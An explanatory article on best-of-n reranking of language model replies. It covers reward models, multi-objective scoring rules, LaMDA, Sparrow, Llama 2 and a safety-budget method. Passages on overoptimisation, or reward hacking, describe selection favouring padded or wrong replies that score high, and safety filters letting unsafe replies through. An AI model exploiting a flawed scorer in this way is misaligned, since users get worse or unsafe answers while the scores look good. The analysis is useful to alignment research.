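# Utility-based reranking of language model replies: scoring candidates on several objectives, and what happens when the scores are wrong

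## What is utility-based reranking?

Utility-based reranking is a way to get a better reply from a language model without retraining it. The model writes several replies to one prompt, and other programs score each reply on objectives such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The system combines each reply's scores into a single number, the utility, and returns only the reply with the highest one. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

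Two OpenAI projects gave the method roughly its present form. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries, most of them of Reddit posts, and trained a model to predict which summary people would prefer. They used the model mainly as a training signal, but they also tried the simpler method of generating many summaries and keeping the one with the top score. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used the same selection method on long answers that versions of GPT-3 wrote after searching the web through a text browser. They generated 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question, and their best system relied on this selection.

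### From prompt to reply

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen alongside blood pressure tablets. The system passes the prompt to the base model, meaning whichever language model writes the candidates, and requests n separate replies, say n = 4. (Elsewhere "base model" often means a raw pretrained model. In reranking, developers have usually fine-tuned it already: Nakano and colleagues sampled from models that they had first trained on human demonstrations.)

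A language model picks each word partly at random, so the four candidates differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. Near zero, the model almost always picks its likeliest next word, so the candidates are nearly identical and there is little to choose between them. Nakano and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8.

Each scorer then reads the prompt together with one candidate and returns a number. Invented ratings might look like this, with a plain average as the utility (how to combine objectives properly is a harder question than an average makes it look):

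| Candidate | Helpfulness | Safety | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that's fine." | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Explains which tablets interact with ibuprofen, suggests a pharmacist | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Declines and recommends a doctor | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Long and detailed, with a wrong dose | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The system sends the second candidate to the user and discards the rest. If helpfulness had been the only objective, the system would have chosen the fourth candidate, even though it contains the wrong dose.

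In symbols, for a prompt $x$, candidates $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a utility $U$, the system returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} U(x, y_i).$$

Reranking does not change the base model's weights, so a developer can replace a scorer or change the balance between objectives without any training run. It requires more computation at the time of use, because the system must generate and score n replies for every one that a user reads.

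### One operation, several names

In most papers on language models, best-of-n, rejection sampling and reranking are names for the same operation. Nakano and colleagues described it under the heading "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)". Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, describes best-of-n as using a reward model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective".

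"Rejection sampling" has two other meanings that can cause confusion. Lambert reserves the term for a training method that generates and scores candidates in the same way, then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones. In statistics, it means drawing from one distribution and accepting each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow another distribution, without selecting a maximum. The language-model version comes close to this on math problems, according to *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025), because a system can accept every solution that reaches the correct answer and drop the others.

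Reranking replies is a different task from reranking retrieved documents. A document reranker orders existing pages by relevance to a query, whereas a reply reranker chooses among texts that the base model has just written. WebGPT used both search and reply selection, with Microsoft's Bing supplying the web pages and a reward model picking the answer. Shared history helps explain why the two tasks are confused. Stiennon and colleagues trace their approach to reward modelling back to "learning to rank", a field that developed partly around search results.

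### What does the scoring

A scorer is anything that assigns a number to a candidate reply. The standard scorer in this literature is the reward model. To make one, developers replace a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the model on choices that people or another model made between pairs of replies. A classifier estimates the probability that a reply belongs to some category, such as toxic or harmless. A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade a reply or pick the better of two. It is much cheaper than human raters, but Liu and colleagues warn that a judge's bias or overconfidence can distort whatever developers build using its judgments.

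A test, or verifier, checks something about the reply, for example by running its code or comparing its final maths answer with the known solution. Such checks are less noisy than learned scores, but they exist only for some tasks, and a program that passes its tests may still come with a rude or useless explanation. "Verifier" can also mean a learned scorer, such as what Lambert calls an outcome reward model. Developers train this model on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and it estimates the probability that a new solution is right. It has no answer key, so it makes mistakes that a real check would not.

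Some scorers compare two replies instead of giving each one a number. Best-of-n still works with these scorers. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the system shuffles the candidates, compares the first two, and then compares the winner of each comparison with the next candidate. It returns the final winner after n − 1 comparisons.

### How to read a reward model's score

Reward models mostly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one reply beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

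$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula. For a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, this means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over all comparisons.

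The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every reply to a given prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine which set of scores is right. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare replies to the same prompt. A score of 3 on one question and a score of 1 on another are therefore not reliable evidence of which reply is better, or of whether either reply is any good. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, which makes the scale easier to read. But that average is taken over a whole dataset, so zero is not a minimum acceptable score for any particular post.

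This does not affect the ranking, since adding the same constant to every candidate's score preserves their order, but it matters when all the candidates are poor. If every reply about ibuprofen had contained the wrong dose, best-of-4 would still have returned one of them, and its score need not have looked unusual. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, describe this as selecting the least bad of many unacceptable options. They propose letting annotators reject every reply when the preference data is collected. If that "outside option" has a score of zero by definition, a reply's score becomes the log-odds that an annotator would choose it over rejecting everything, and a positive score means acceptable. The standard for acceptability varies with the prompt, as it should, since people tolerate small errors in a poem that they would not tolerate in a factual answer. At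 least one earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for cases where neither reply was valid, but Rho and Lee report that it was used only to exclude those cases.

The formula also assumes that one hidden scale fits everyone. Annotators differ in expertise, care and values, and Liu and colleagues point out that ignoring this can bias the scores. A reward model trained on the pooled choices of people who disagree still returns a single score, which doesn't show that they disagreed.

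### Changing the model instead

A developer can also change the model's weights by training it on examples or comparisons, and the case for reranking depends on how it compares with such training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies by raising the probability of each successive word in them. It needs good examples, and people often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an ideal one. Stiennon and colleagues also objected that the training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms.

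Preference optimisation trains the weights towards preferred replies. Its usual forms come with a limit on how far the model may move, and the usual measure of that movement is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. For a new distribution of replies $P$ and the base model's distribution $Q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two outcomes are enough to see how it behaves. Say a base model answers some question formally half the time and casually half the time, and the scorer always rates the formal reply higher. Best-of-2 returns a casual reply only when both candidates are casual, which happens one time in four. The formal share rises from 50% to 75%, and the divergence is $0.75 \ln 1.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.5$, or about 0.13 nats. A system that returned the formal reply every time would sit at $\ln 2$, about 0.69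 nats. Rare replies cost far more: always returning something that the base model writes once in a hundred attempts comes to $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats. As the example shows, the measure applies to best-of-n even though no weights move, so one can place reranked and retrained models on the same scale.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts by training a reward model on comparisons. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The objective is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

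$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training and $\beta$ is the price of each nat of movement. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the model from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the replies close to those that the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve more trust.

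Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model. The objective above has a known solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

in which the new model multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solve this for $r$ and the score turns into $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between new and old probabilities, plus a term in $Z(x)$ that is the same for every reply to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so that term drops out. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the comparisons, by adjusting the language model itself. DPO therefore inherits the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model along with its convenience.

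### Utility and true quality

All of these methods maximise a score. True quality, meaning what the developer actually wants from a reply, is something else, and the utility only estimates it. One can write the relation as

$$U(x,y) = Q(x,y) + e(x,y),$$

with $Q$ for true quality (no longer the distribution in the KL formula) and $e$ for the scorer's error on that particular reply. If the errors never changed the order of the replies, there would be no trouble. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) contains a proof that a reward model which ranks all replies correctly is optimal for best-of-n, whatever the base model and whatever n. (Curiously, this does not carry over to RLHF, where the same work shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one.) No learned scorer ranks everything correctly.

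No one can measure true quality directly either, so experiments use human judgement or a stronger scorer instead, both of which have errors. Stiennon and colleagues used their own judgement to decide what makes a good summary and hired labellers to apply that standard. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reranking carries this risk because it maximises an estimate, making the utility a target on every prompt. If a scorer gives slightly too much credit for length, the error may hardly show across ordinary replies, particularly if longer replies do tend to be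 better. But the top-scoring reply out of a thousand may well have won because of padding.

Overoptimisation occurs when a developer selects or trains so hard on a score that true quality falls while the score still rises. Many papers call it reward hacking. Stiennon and colleagues saw it in 2020 when they trained too hard against an early reward model, and Liu and colleagues caution that a larger n may raise the risk for best-of-n. An inflated score alone is not overoptimisation, because the winning candidate can be worse than its utility suggests and still be better than a reply drawn at random.

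## How are several objectives combined into one utility?

A plain average is one way to combine several scores into a utility, but other rules often select a different reply from the same scores. Suppose a user asks how to clear mould off a bathroom ceiling and the base model writes four candidate replies. A gives a fast method that relies on strong chemicals and mentions few precautions. B gives a slower method with some warnings. C is cautious and well sourced but thin on instructions, and D declines to help. Three scorers rate each candidate from 0 to 1 on helpfulness, harmlessness and factual support (how well sources back up its claims). D does well on factual support because it claims almost nothing. The scores are invented.

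| | A | B | C | D (refusal) | Reply returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | |
| Harmlessness | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | |
| Factual support | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | |
| *Utility with equal weights* | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.70 | C |
| *Utility with weights 0.7, 0.15, 0.15* | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 | A |
| *Product of the scores* | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 | C |
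| *Minimum of the scores* | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B |
| *Harmlessness filter at 0.5, then helpfulness* | removed | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B |

The commonest rule is the weighted sum. With scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ on $m$ objectives, it is

$$U(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\, s_j(x,y), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, treat the weights as a description of one person's preferences, so two users can have different utilities built from the same scores. (Their method combines several models word by word instead of reranking.) The ratio of two weights sets how much of one score makes up for a loss in the other. With equal weights, an extra 0.1 of helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.1 in harmlessness. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.15 on each of the other two objectives, the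 same gain makes up for a loss of 0.47, which is how A wins despite its poor harmlessness score.

When the utility is the product of the scores, doubling one score makes up for halving another, and a score near zero pulls the utility down even if the other scores are high. Using the minimum ranks each reply by its worst score, so high scores on other objectives can't make up for a low one, and a single noisy scorer can determine the outcome.

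A safety filter removes every candidate whose safety score is below a threshold, and the other scores determine the ranking of the rest. Like a weight, the threshold affects which reply is chosen. A threshold between 0.40 and 0.80 leads to B, one between 0.80 and 0.95 leads to C, and one between 0.95 and 0.99 leaves only the refusal. Above 0.99 no candidate passes, so the developer also needs a fallback, such as a stock refusal or a fresh batch of candidates. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows that a filter can also let through a few unsafe replies that the ranking step then favours.

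Two more rules come from work on training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lexicographic rule, which ranks replies by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Exact ties almost never occur with continuous scores, so putting harmlessness first would return D here. The training method in *CONCUR* (2026) uses gates, which make one score depend on another. For example, a reply's reward for being short depends on its success at the task. Without this gate, a short wrong answer could be rewarded for brevity.

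### Why the scales matter

Best-of-n only has to rank candidates for one prompt. The difference in utility between two of them is

$$U(x,y) - U(x,y') = \sum_j w_j \big[s_j(x,y) - s_j(x,y')\big],$$

so an objective on which the candidates barely differ adds almost nothing, whatever its weight. A score's influence is its weight times its spread among the candidates.

If the helpfulness scorer reported values from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, equal weights would no longer give the objectives equal influence on the total. A's total would be 10.1 and C's 7.4, and the system would return A. *SAW* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a training task, where a format score is either 0 or 1 and a score for correct tool calls runs from −3 to 3. Simply adding the two scores lets correctness move the total six times as far as format can.

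The candidates' scores can also have no spread. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates, the best of which has a quality of 0.90. If a model judge gives all four the same top mark, the system chooses at random, and the expected quality of its choice is about 0.74. A judge can fail this way even if it agrees well with a better scorer across a whole dataset, because much of that agreement may come from telling easy prompts from hard ones.

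The usual remedy is to standardise each score before adding it:

$$z_j(x,y) = \frac{s_j(x,y) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the score's mean and $\sigma_j$ its standard deviation. The question is over which replies to compute them. GDPO, a training method that both *CONCUR* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describe, uses the group of replies to the same prompt. That gives every objective the same spread on every prompt, so the weights mean what they appear to mean.

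In reranking, standardising within the batch can let a losing reply change which reply wins, as the four replies show. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, C wins on the raw scores whether or not D is in the batch. On the standardised scores, C wins when D is present and A wins when D is absent. D comes last on both the raw and the standardised scores, but its helpfulness of 0.20 widens the spread on that objective, so A's lead in helpfulness counts for less. Whether the user gets the cautious answer or the risky one can therefore depend on whether the base model also wrote a refusal.

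Standardising within the batch also magnifies trivial differences. If all the candidates for a pancake recipe have harmlessness scores between 0.98 and 0.99, standardising gives those scores the same spread as the helpfulness scores, even if helpfulness varies widely. Computing $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ once, over replies to many prompts, avoids both problems. Harmlessness then has little influence on how recipes are ranked and a lot on how answers about medication are ranked, which seems right.

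A reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the ranking under a weighted sum, but it can under a product. A product of raw reward scores also has no clear meaning, and two negative scores even give a positive product. Anyone multiplying scores should first convert them into something like probabilities.

### Replies that no weighting selects

A weighted sum has another limitation that no choice of weights can repair. Consider only helpfulness and harmlessness, and replace B with a slightly weaker reply that scores 0.70 and 0.60. It is still undominated, meaning that no other candidate matches or beats it on both objectives: A is less harmless, and C and D are less helpful. Yet no weighting selects it. If $w$ is the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on harmlessness, the new B beats A only when

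$$0.70w + 0.60(1-w) > 0.90w + 0.40(1-w), \quad\text{that is, } w < 0.5,$$

and it beats C only when $w > 0.7$. With its original scores, by contrast, B wins for any $w$ between about 0.43 and 0.73.

A graph with one objective on each axis shows why. The straight line from A to C passes through a harmlessness of about 0.71 where helpfulness is 0.70. The new B lies below that line, and a weighted sum selects only candidates on the outer edge of the plotted points. A weighted product also fails to select B, since taking logarithms turns it into a weighted sum. The minimum rule and the filter at 0.5 both select B.

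This may not be a fault if we judge by average scores. A system that returned A on 43% of such occasions and C on the rest would average 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.71 for harmlessness, which is better than always returning the new B. But 43% of users would get a reply with a harmlessness of 0.40, so a developer who cares about each reply has a reason to prefer the filter.

### LaMDA, Sparrow and Llama 2

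Three well-known chat systems from 2022 and 2023 combined their scores in three different ways. For LaMDA, a family of Google dialogue models, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, used a filter followed by a weighted sum. They trained the model to rate its own candidates as well as write them. The system first dropped candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, then ranked the rest by

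$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

A sensible reply makes sense in context and does not contradict the earlier conversation. Sensibleness alone is a poor target. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a bot that scores 70% on it by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". They gave sensibleness three times the weight of specificity and interestingness because this worked well across their metrics. It may have counted for even more than its weight, since under the labelling rules any reply that was not sensible was also marked as neither specific nor interesting.

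LaMDA's formula left out factual support, which the model handled separately by learning to look up claims with a search tool and rewrite its draft. Thoppilan and colleagues reported significant gains in safety and quality, but they had also fine-tuned the model on 800,000 dialogue turns selected with the same scorers, so reranking alone does not account for the gains.

DeepMind's Sparrow multiplied. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, drew eight candidates, four of them written with web search results to hand and four without. One reward model predicted which reply people would prefer. Another estimated, for each of a list of rules such as "Do not offer financial advice", the probability that the reply followed it. With $m$ rules, the utility was

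$$U = \frac{e^{R_{\text{pref}}}}{e^{R_{\text{pref}}} + e^{\bar R_{\text{pref}}}} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} R_{\text{rule}_i} \right)^{1/m},$$

where $\bar R_{\text{pref}}$ is the average preference score on a validation set. The fraction equals $\sigma(R_{\text{pref}} - \bar R_{\text{pref}})$, which under the Bradley-Terry model is the probability that people would prefer this reply to one with an average score. It puts the preference score on a scale from 0 to 1, where multiplying makes sense.

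The other factor is a geometric mean, which penalises replies that are doubtful on many rules but doesn't let doubt about one rule disqualify a reply. Sparrow's training covered 23 rules. If the mean runs over all of them, and a reply certainly follows 22 but has only a 10% chance of having followed the last, the factor is $0.1^{1/23}$, or about 0.90. That lowers the reply's utility by about 10%, whereas a plain product would lower it by 90%. A reply of average appeal could make up that 10% by scoring about a fifth of a point higher on preference.

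People preferred the replies more often with reranking, whether the underlying model was prompted, fine-tuned or trained by reinforcement learning. The best system combined reinforcement learning with reranking over eight candidates. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, though the methods brought no improvement on several rules, including those against medical advice, legal advice and stereotypes. For the reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues standardised the preference score and the average rule score with running means and standard deviations, then added them instead of using the product.

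Meta's Llama 2 switched between scorers. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for safety, $R_s$, and helpfulness, $R_h$, because a single model had trouble learning both. The combined score for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ was

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as a safety prompt, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies that fell below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe replies. For the mould question, the rule would return the refusal if the prompt were tagged and A if it were not, since even A scores above 0.15 for safety. The rule can also rank a less safe reply above a safer one. If the prompt is untagged, a reply with a safety score of 0.14 keeps that score and so outranks a reply above the safety threshold with a helpfulness score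 of 0.05.

This rule was used in training, although it looks like a reranking rule. *Llama 2* defines it as the reward for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, after two further steps that undo the reward model's logistic function and standardise the result. These steps preserve the order of the scores, so they would make no difference to a reranker. Meta's developers also sampled many replies to a prompt and kept the best one, but they used those replies to fine-tune the model. The paper is therefore evidence about how to combine scores, not about reranking at the time of use.

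### Weights that depend on the prompt

Llama 2's tag was a crude form of an idea that researchers have since developed further. A question about mixing medicines calls for more weight on safety than a maths problem does, and fixed weights cannot provide this. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a reward model called ArmoRM to predict 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small "gating" network then reads a representation of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. In symbols,

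$$U(x,y) = \sum_{j} g_j(x)\, r'_j(x,y).$$

Wang and colleagues trained the gate on pairwise preferences with the rest of the model frozen. The prime on $r'_j$ marks a correction for length. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights would have carried that bias into the total. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating, choosing the multiple so that the corrected rating no longer correlated with the verbosity rating across a reference dataset.

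On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rate the better of two replies higher, ArmoRM scored 89.0 in 2024, compared with 83.6 for the standard Bradley-Terry reward model it was built from. Accuracy improved most on reasoning and difficult chat prompts, and fell slightly on ordinary chat. It is hard to say how much the gate contributed, because ArmoRM was also trained on more data and the comparison included no version with fixed weights. A follow-up, *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024), applied the same kind of gate to a predicted distribution for each rating instead of a single value.

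In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used weights that depend on the prompt for models that read images as well as text. They had GPT-4o rate each reply five times for helpfulness and harmlessness, each time choosing one of five pairs of weights, such as 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.0 for harmlessness when only helpfulness matters for the query. When the five ratings agreed more closely on one objective than on the other, the researchers shifted weight towards that objective.

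Wen and colleagues then compared three reward models on pairs of replies whose labelled scores differed by at least two points. A model with one overall score picked the better reply 79.1% of the time. A model that learned the separate scores first and then how to combine them reached 85.5%, and one that learned both together reached 96.3%. But the correct answers came from the same GPT-4o labelling process as the training data, so these figures measure how well each model reproduced GPT-4o's judgement, and people might have weighted the objectives differently. Wen and colleagues used the resulting reward model to train a language model, not to rerank replies.

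*Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) is closer to reranking in that the model's parameters never change. Each query comes with a weight $w_t$, and the system maximises $w_t$ times utility plus $(1-w_t)$ times safety. But it chooses among instructions to put before the query rather than among finished replies.

All of these methods use the same weights for every candidate reply to a given prompt. The utility for that prompt is therefore still an ordinary weighted sum, which passes over compromises like the weaker B. If the gate misclassifies a dangerous request as harmless, it applies the wrong weights to every candidate. Llama 2's threshold offered some protection against this because it depended on the reply as well as the prompt.

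### Deriving the weight from a safety budget

Somebody still has to decide how much safety is worth. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, published in July 2026, propose that the developer set a limit on average harm and calculate the weight from it. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ that gives higher numbers to more harmful replies. It starts from a problem that an earlier training method, Safe RLHF, had posed in 2023:

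$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\tau$ is the harm budget, and the averages run over prompts and over the replies that $\pi$ returns.

The standard way to handle such a limit, due to Lagrange, is to replace it with a price. Every unit of cost now reduces the score by $\lambda \ge 0$, which gives the utility

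$$U_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the best distribution of replies is the exponential form that also underlies DPO, with this utility in place of the reward:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}.$$

Substituting it back leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, known as the dual function:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\right] + \lambda\tau.$$

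The right price is the $\lambda$ that minimises $g$. Its slope is

$$g'(\lambda) = \tau - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\lambda}[c(x,y)],$$

the budget minus the average cost at that price. The second derivative is the variance of the cost divided by $\beta$, which is never negative, so average cost can only fall or stay level as the price rises. That makes the search easy. If average cost at some $\lambda$ is over budget, the price is too low; if it is under budget, the price is too high, unless $\lambda$ is already zero. Halving the interval each time soon finds the point where average cost equals $\tau$. Economists call such a $\lambda$ a shadow price. It measures how much of the objective the developer would give up for each further unit of tightening in the budget.

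Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 replies from the base model for each of 2,000 calibration prompts and scored all 40,000. Changing $\lambda$ only changes how much each scored reply counts in the average, so the search needs no further text generation. To guard against differences between the calibration prompts and real ones, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and kept the 97.5th percentile of the resulting $\lambda$ values. The resampling took about two minutes.

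For the mould question, take helpfulness as $r$ and one minus harmlessness as $c$. The system returns A when the multiplier on $c$ is below 0.375, B from 0.375 to 1.33, C from 1.33 to 8.75, and the refusal above 8.75. Ranking by a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness gives the same choices as the weight shifts from helpfulness to harmlessness. LARA's utility is such a sum, and LARA adds a way to set the weight.

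### Does the budget hold?

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two small models that they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human labels for helpfulness and harm. They used best-of-20 and chose budgets of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, because the Llama model's replies already had low costs. The calibrated prices were 0.6 and 2.0. In both cases lower prices broke the budget, and higher ones met it at an unnecessary loss of helpfulness. The calibrated price also met the budget on the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.2-3B they varied the budget as well:

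| Budget $\tau$ | Price $\lambda$ | Average cost under best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none exists | infeasible |

Choosing replies for helpfulness alone met the harm score limit of −3. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 required a penalty weight ten times as large, because the system was running out of safer replies to choose from. No penalty weight was large enough to meet a limit of −5.

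Whether users would notice the difference is less clear. When two larger public reward and cost models scored replies to 1,024 test prompts, best-of-20 with the calibrated weight on harm had the best trade-off among the methods that leave the Llama model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better. With no weight on harm, the best-of-20 replies were highly harmful. GPT-4o-mini, rating replies to the same prompts from 1 to 10, also ranked Safe RLHF first, but it gave best-of-20 nearly the same ratings whether the harm weight $\lambda$ was 0, 0.6 or 2.0.

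Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the public models' ratings, so it may have been rating general quality in both cases. This is plausible, but the public models may instead be the less reliable judges, since they may make the same errors as the models whose scores LARA was maximising. No human raters settled the question.

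The theory covers the exponential distribution $\pi_\lambda$, which best-of-n only approximates. It therefore doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that the calibrated $\lambda$ corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem for methods such as best-of-n. For example, suppose the base model writes a harmless reply (cost 0) or a harmful one (cost 1) with equal probability, and the harmless reply's utility is higher by exactly $\beta$. Then $\pi_\lambda$ returns the harmless reply 73% of the time, for an average cost of 0.27. If the lead shrinks to a tenth of $\beta$, the average cost rises to about 0.48. Regardless of the size of the lead, best-of-20 returns the harmful reply only when all twenty candidates are harmful, which happens for about one prompt in a million.

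*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the distribution best-of-n produces need not belong to the family a theorist compares it with. The number of candidates does not appear in $g(\lambda)$, yet it clearly affects the average cost. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this effect and advise using at least as many candidates as there were replies per calibration prompt. In the Llama experiment the approximation was good, with average costs about 0.13 below most of the budgets that required a positive price. This result comes from one setup, so a developer who changes n should measure the cost again.

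Chittepu and colleagues also prove that a price estimated from a finite sample will be close to the ideal one, but the theorem does not cover their own calibration, which used 20 replies per prompt. The theorem requires an error term, which shrinks as the number of replies per prompt grows, to be below a limit set by the other constants. Even with the most favourable constants, this takes more than 500 replies per prompt. The estimate evidently worked with far fewer replies than this worst-case bound requires, so the support for it is again experimental.

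The budget is hard to interpret because the cost model also has an arbitrary zero point. A developer cannot tell whether an average cost of −4 is safe enough without reading replies or having people label them.

Most importantly, the constraint limits only the average cost. If 95 of 100 replies have a cost of −4.5 and the other five have a cost of 5.5, the average is −4 and the constraint is met. Yet those five replies are ten points worse than the rest, an enormous gap on a Bradley-Terry scale. The average also runs across prompts, so very safe answers to harmless questions can offset dangerous answers to other prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note in an appendix that controlling expected cost can miss rare but severe failures.

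The weight $\lambda$ also doesn't rule out any particular reply. At $\lambda = 0.6$, a candidate scored five points more harmful than its rival still wins if its helpfulness score is more than three points higher. A developer who wants to limit the harm of every reply has to add a filter on $c$, but the filter limits only the cost model's score, which may be wrong.

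## How does choosing among n candidates change what the model says?

Best-of-n uses any utility only to rank the candidates, so much of the effect of selection does not depend on the scorer. This is easiest to see when each score is replaced with a percentile. A reply's percentile $u$ is the probability that a new reply from the base model to the same prompt would score lower. If no two replies tie, the percentile of a single random reply is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

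The winner lies below a given percentile $u$ only if all n candidates do. The candidates are independent, so the probability of that is $u^n$, and differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

$$p_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}.$$

This is also the factor by which selection multiplies each reply's original probability. With n = 16, the very best replies become 16 times as likely, and a reply at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely. Replies below the 83rd percentile become less likely, and the probability of a reply at the 50th percentile falls by a factor of about 2,000.

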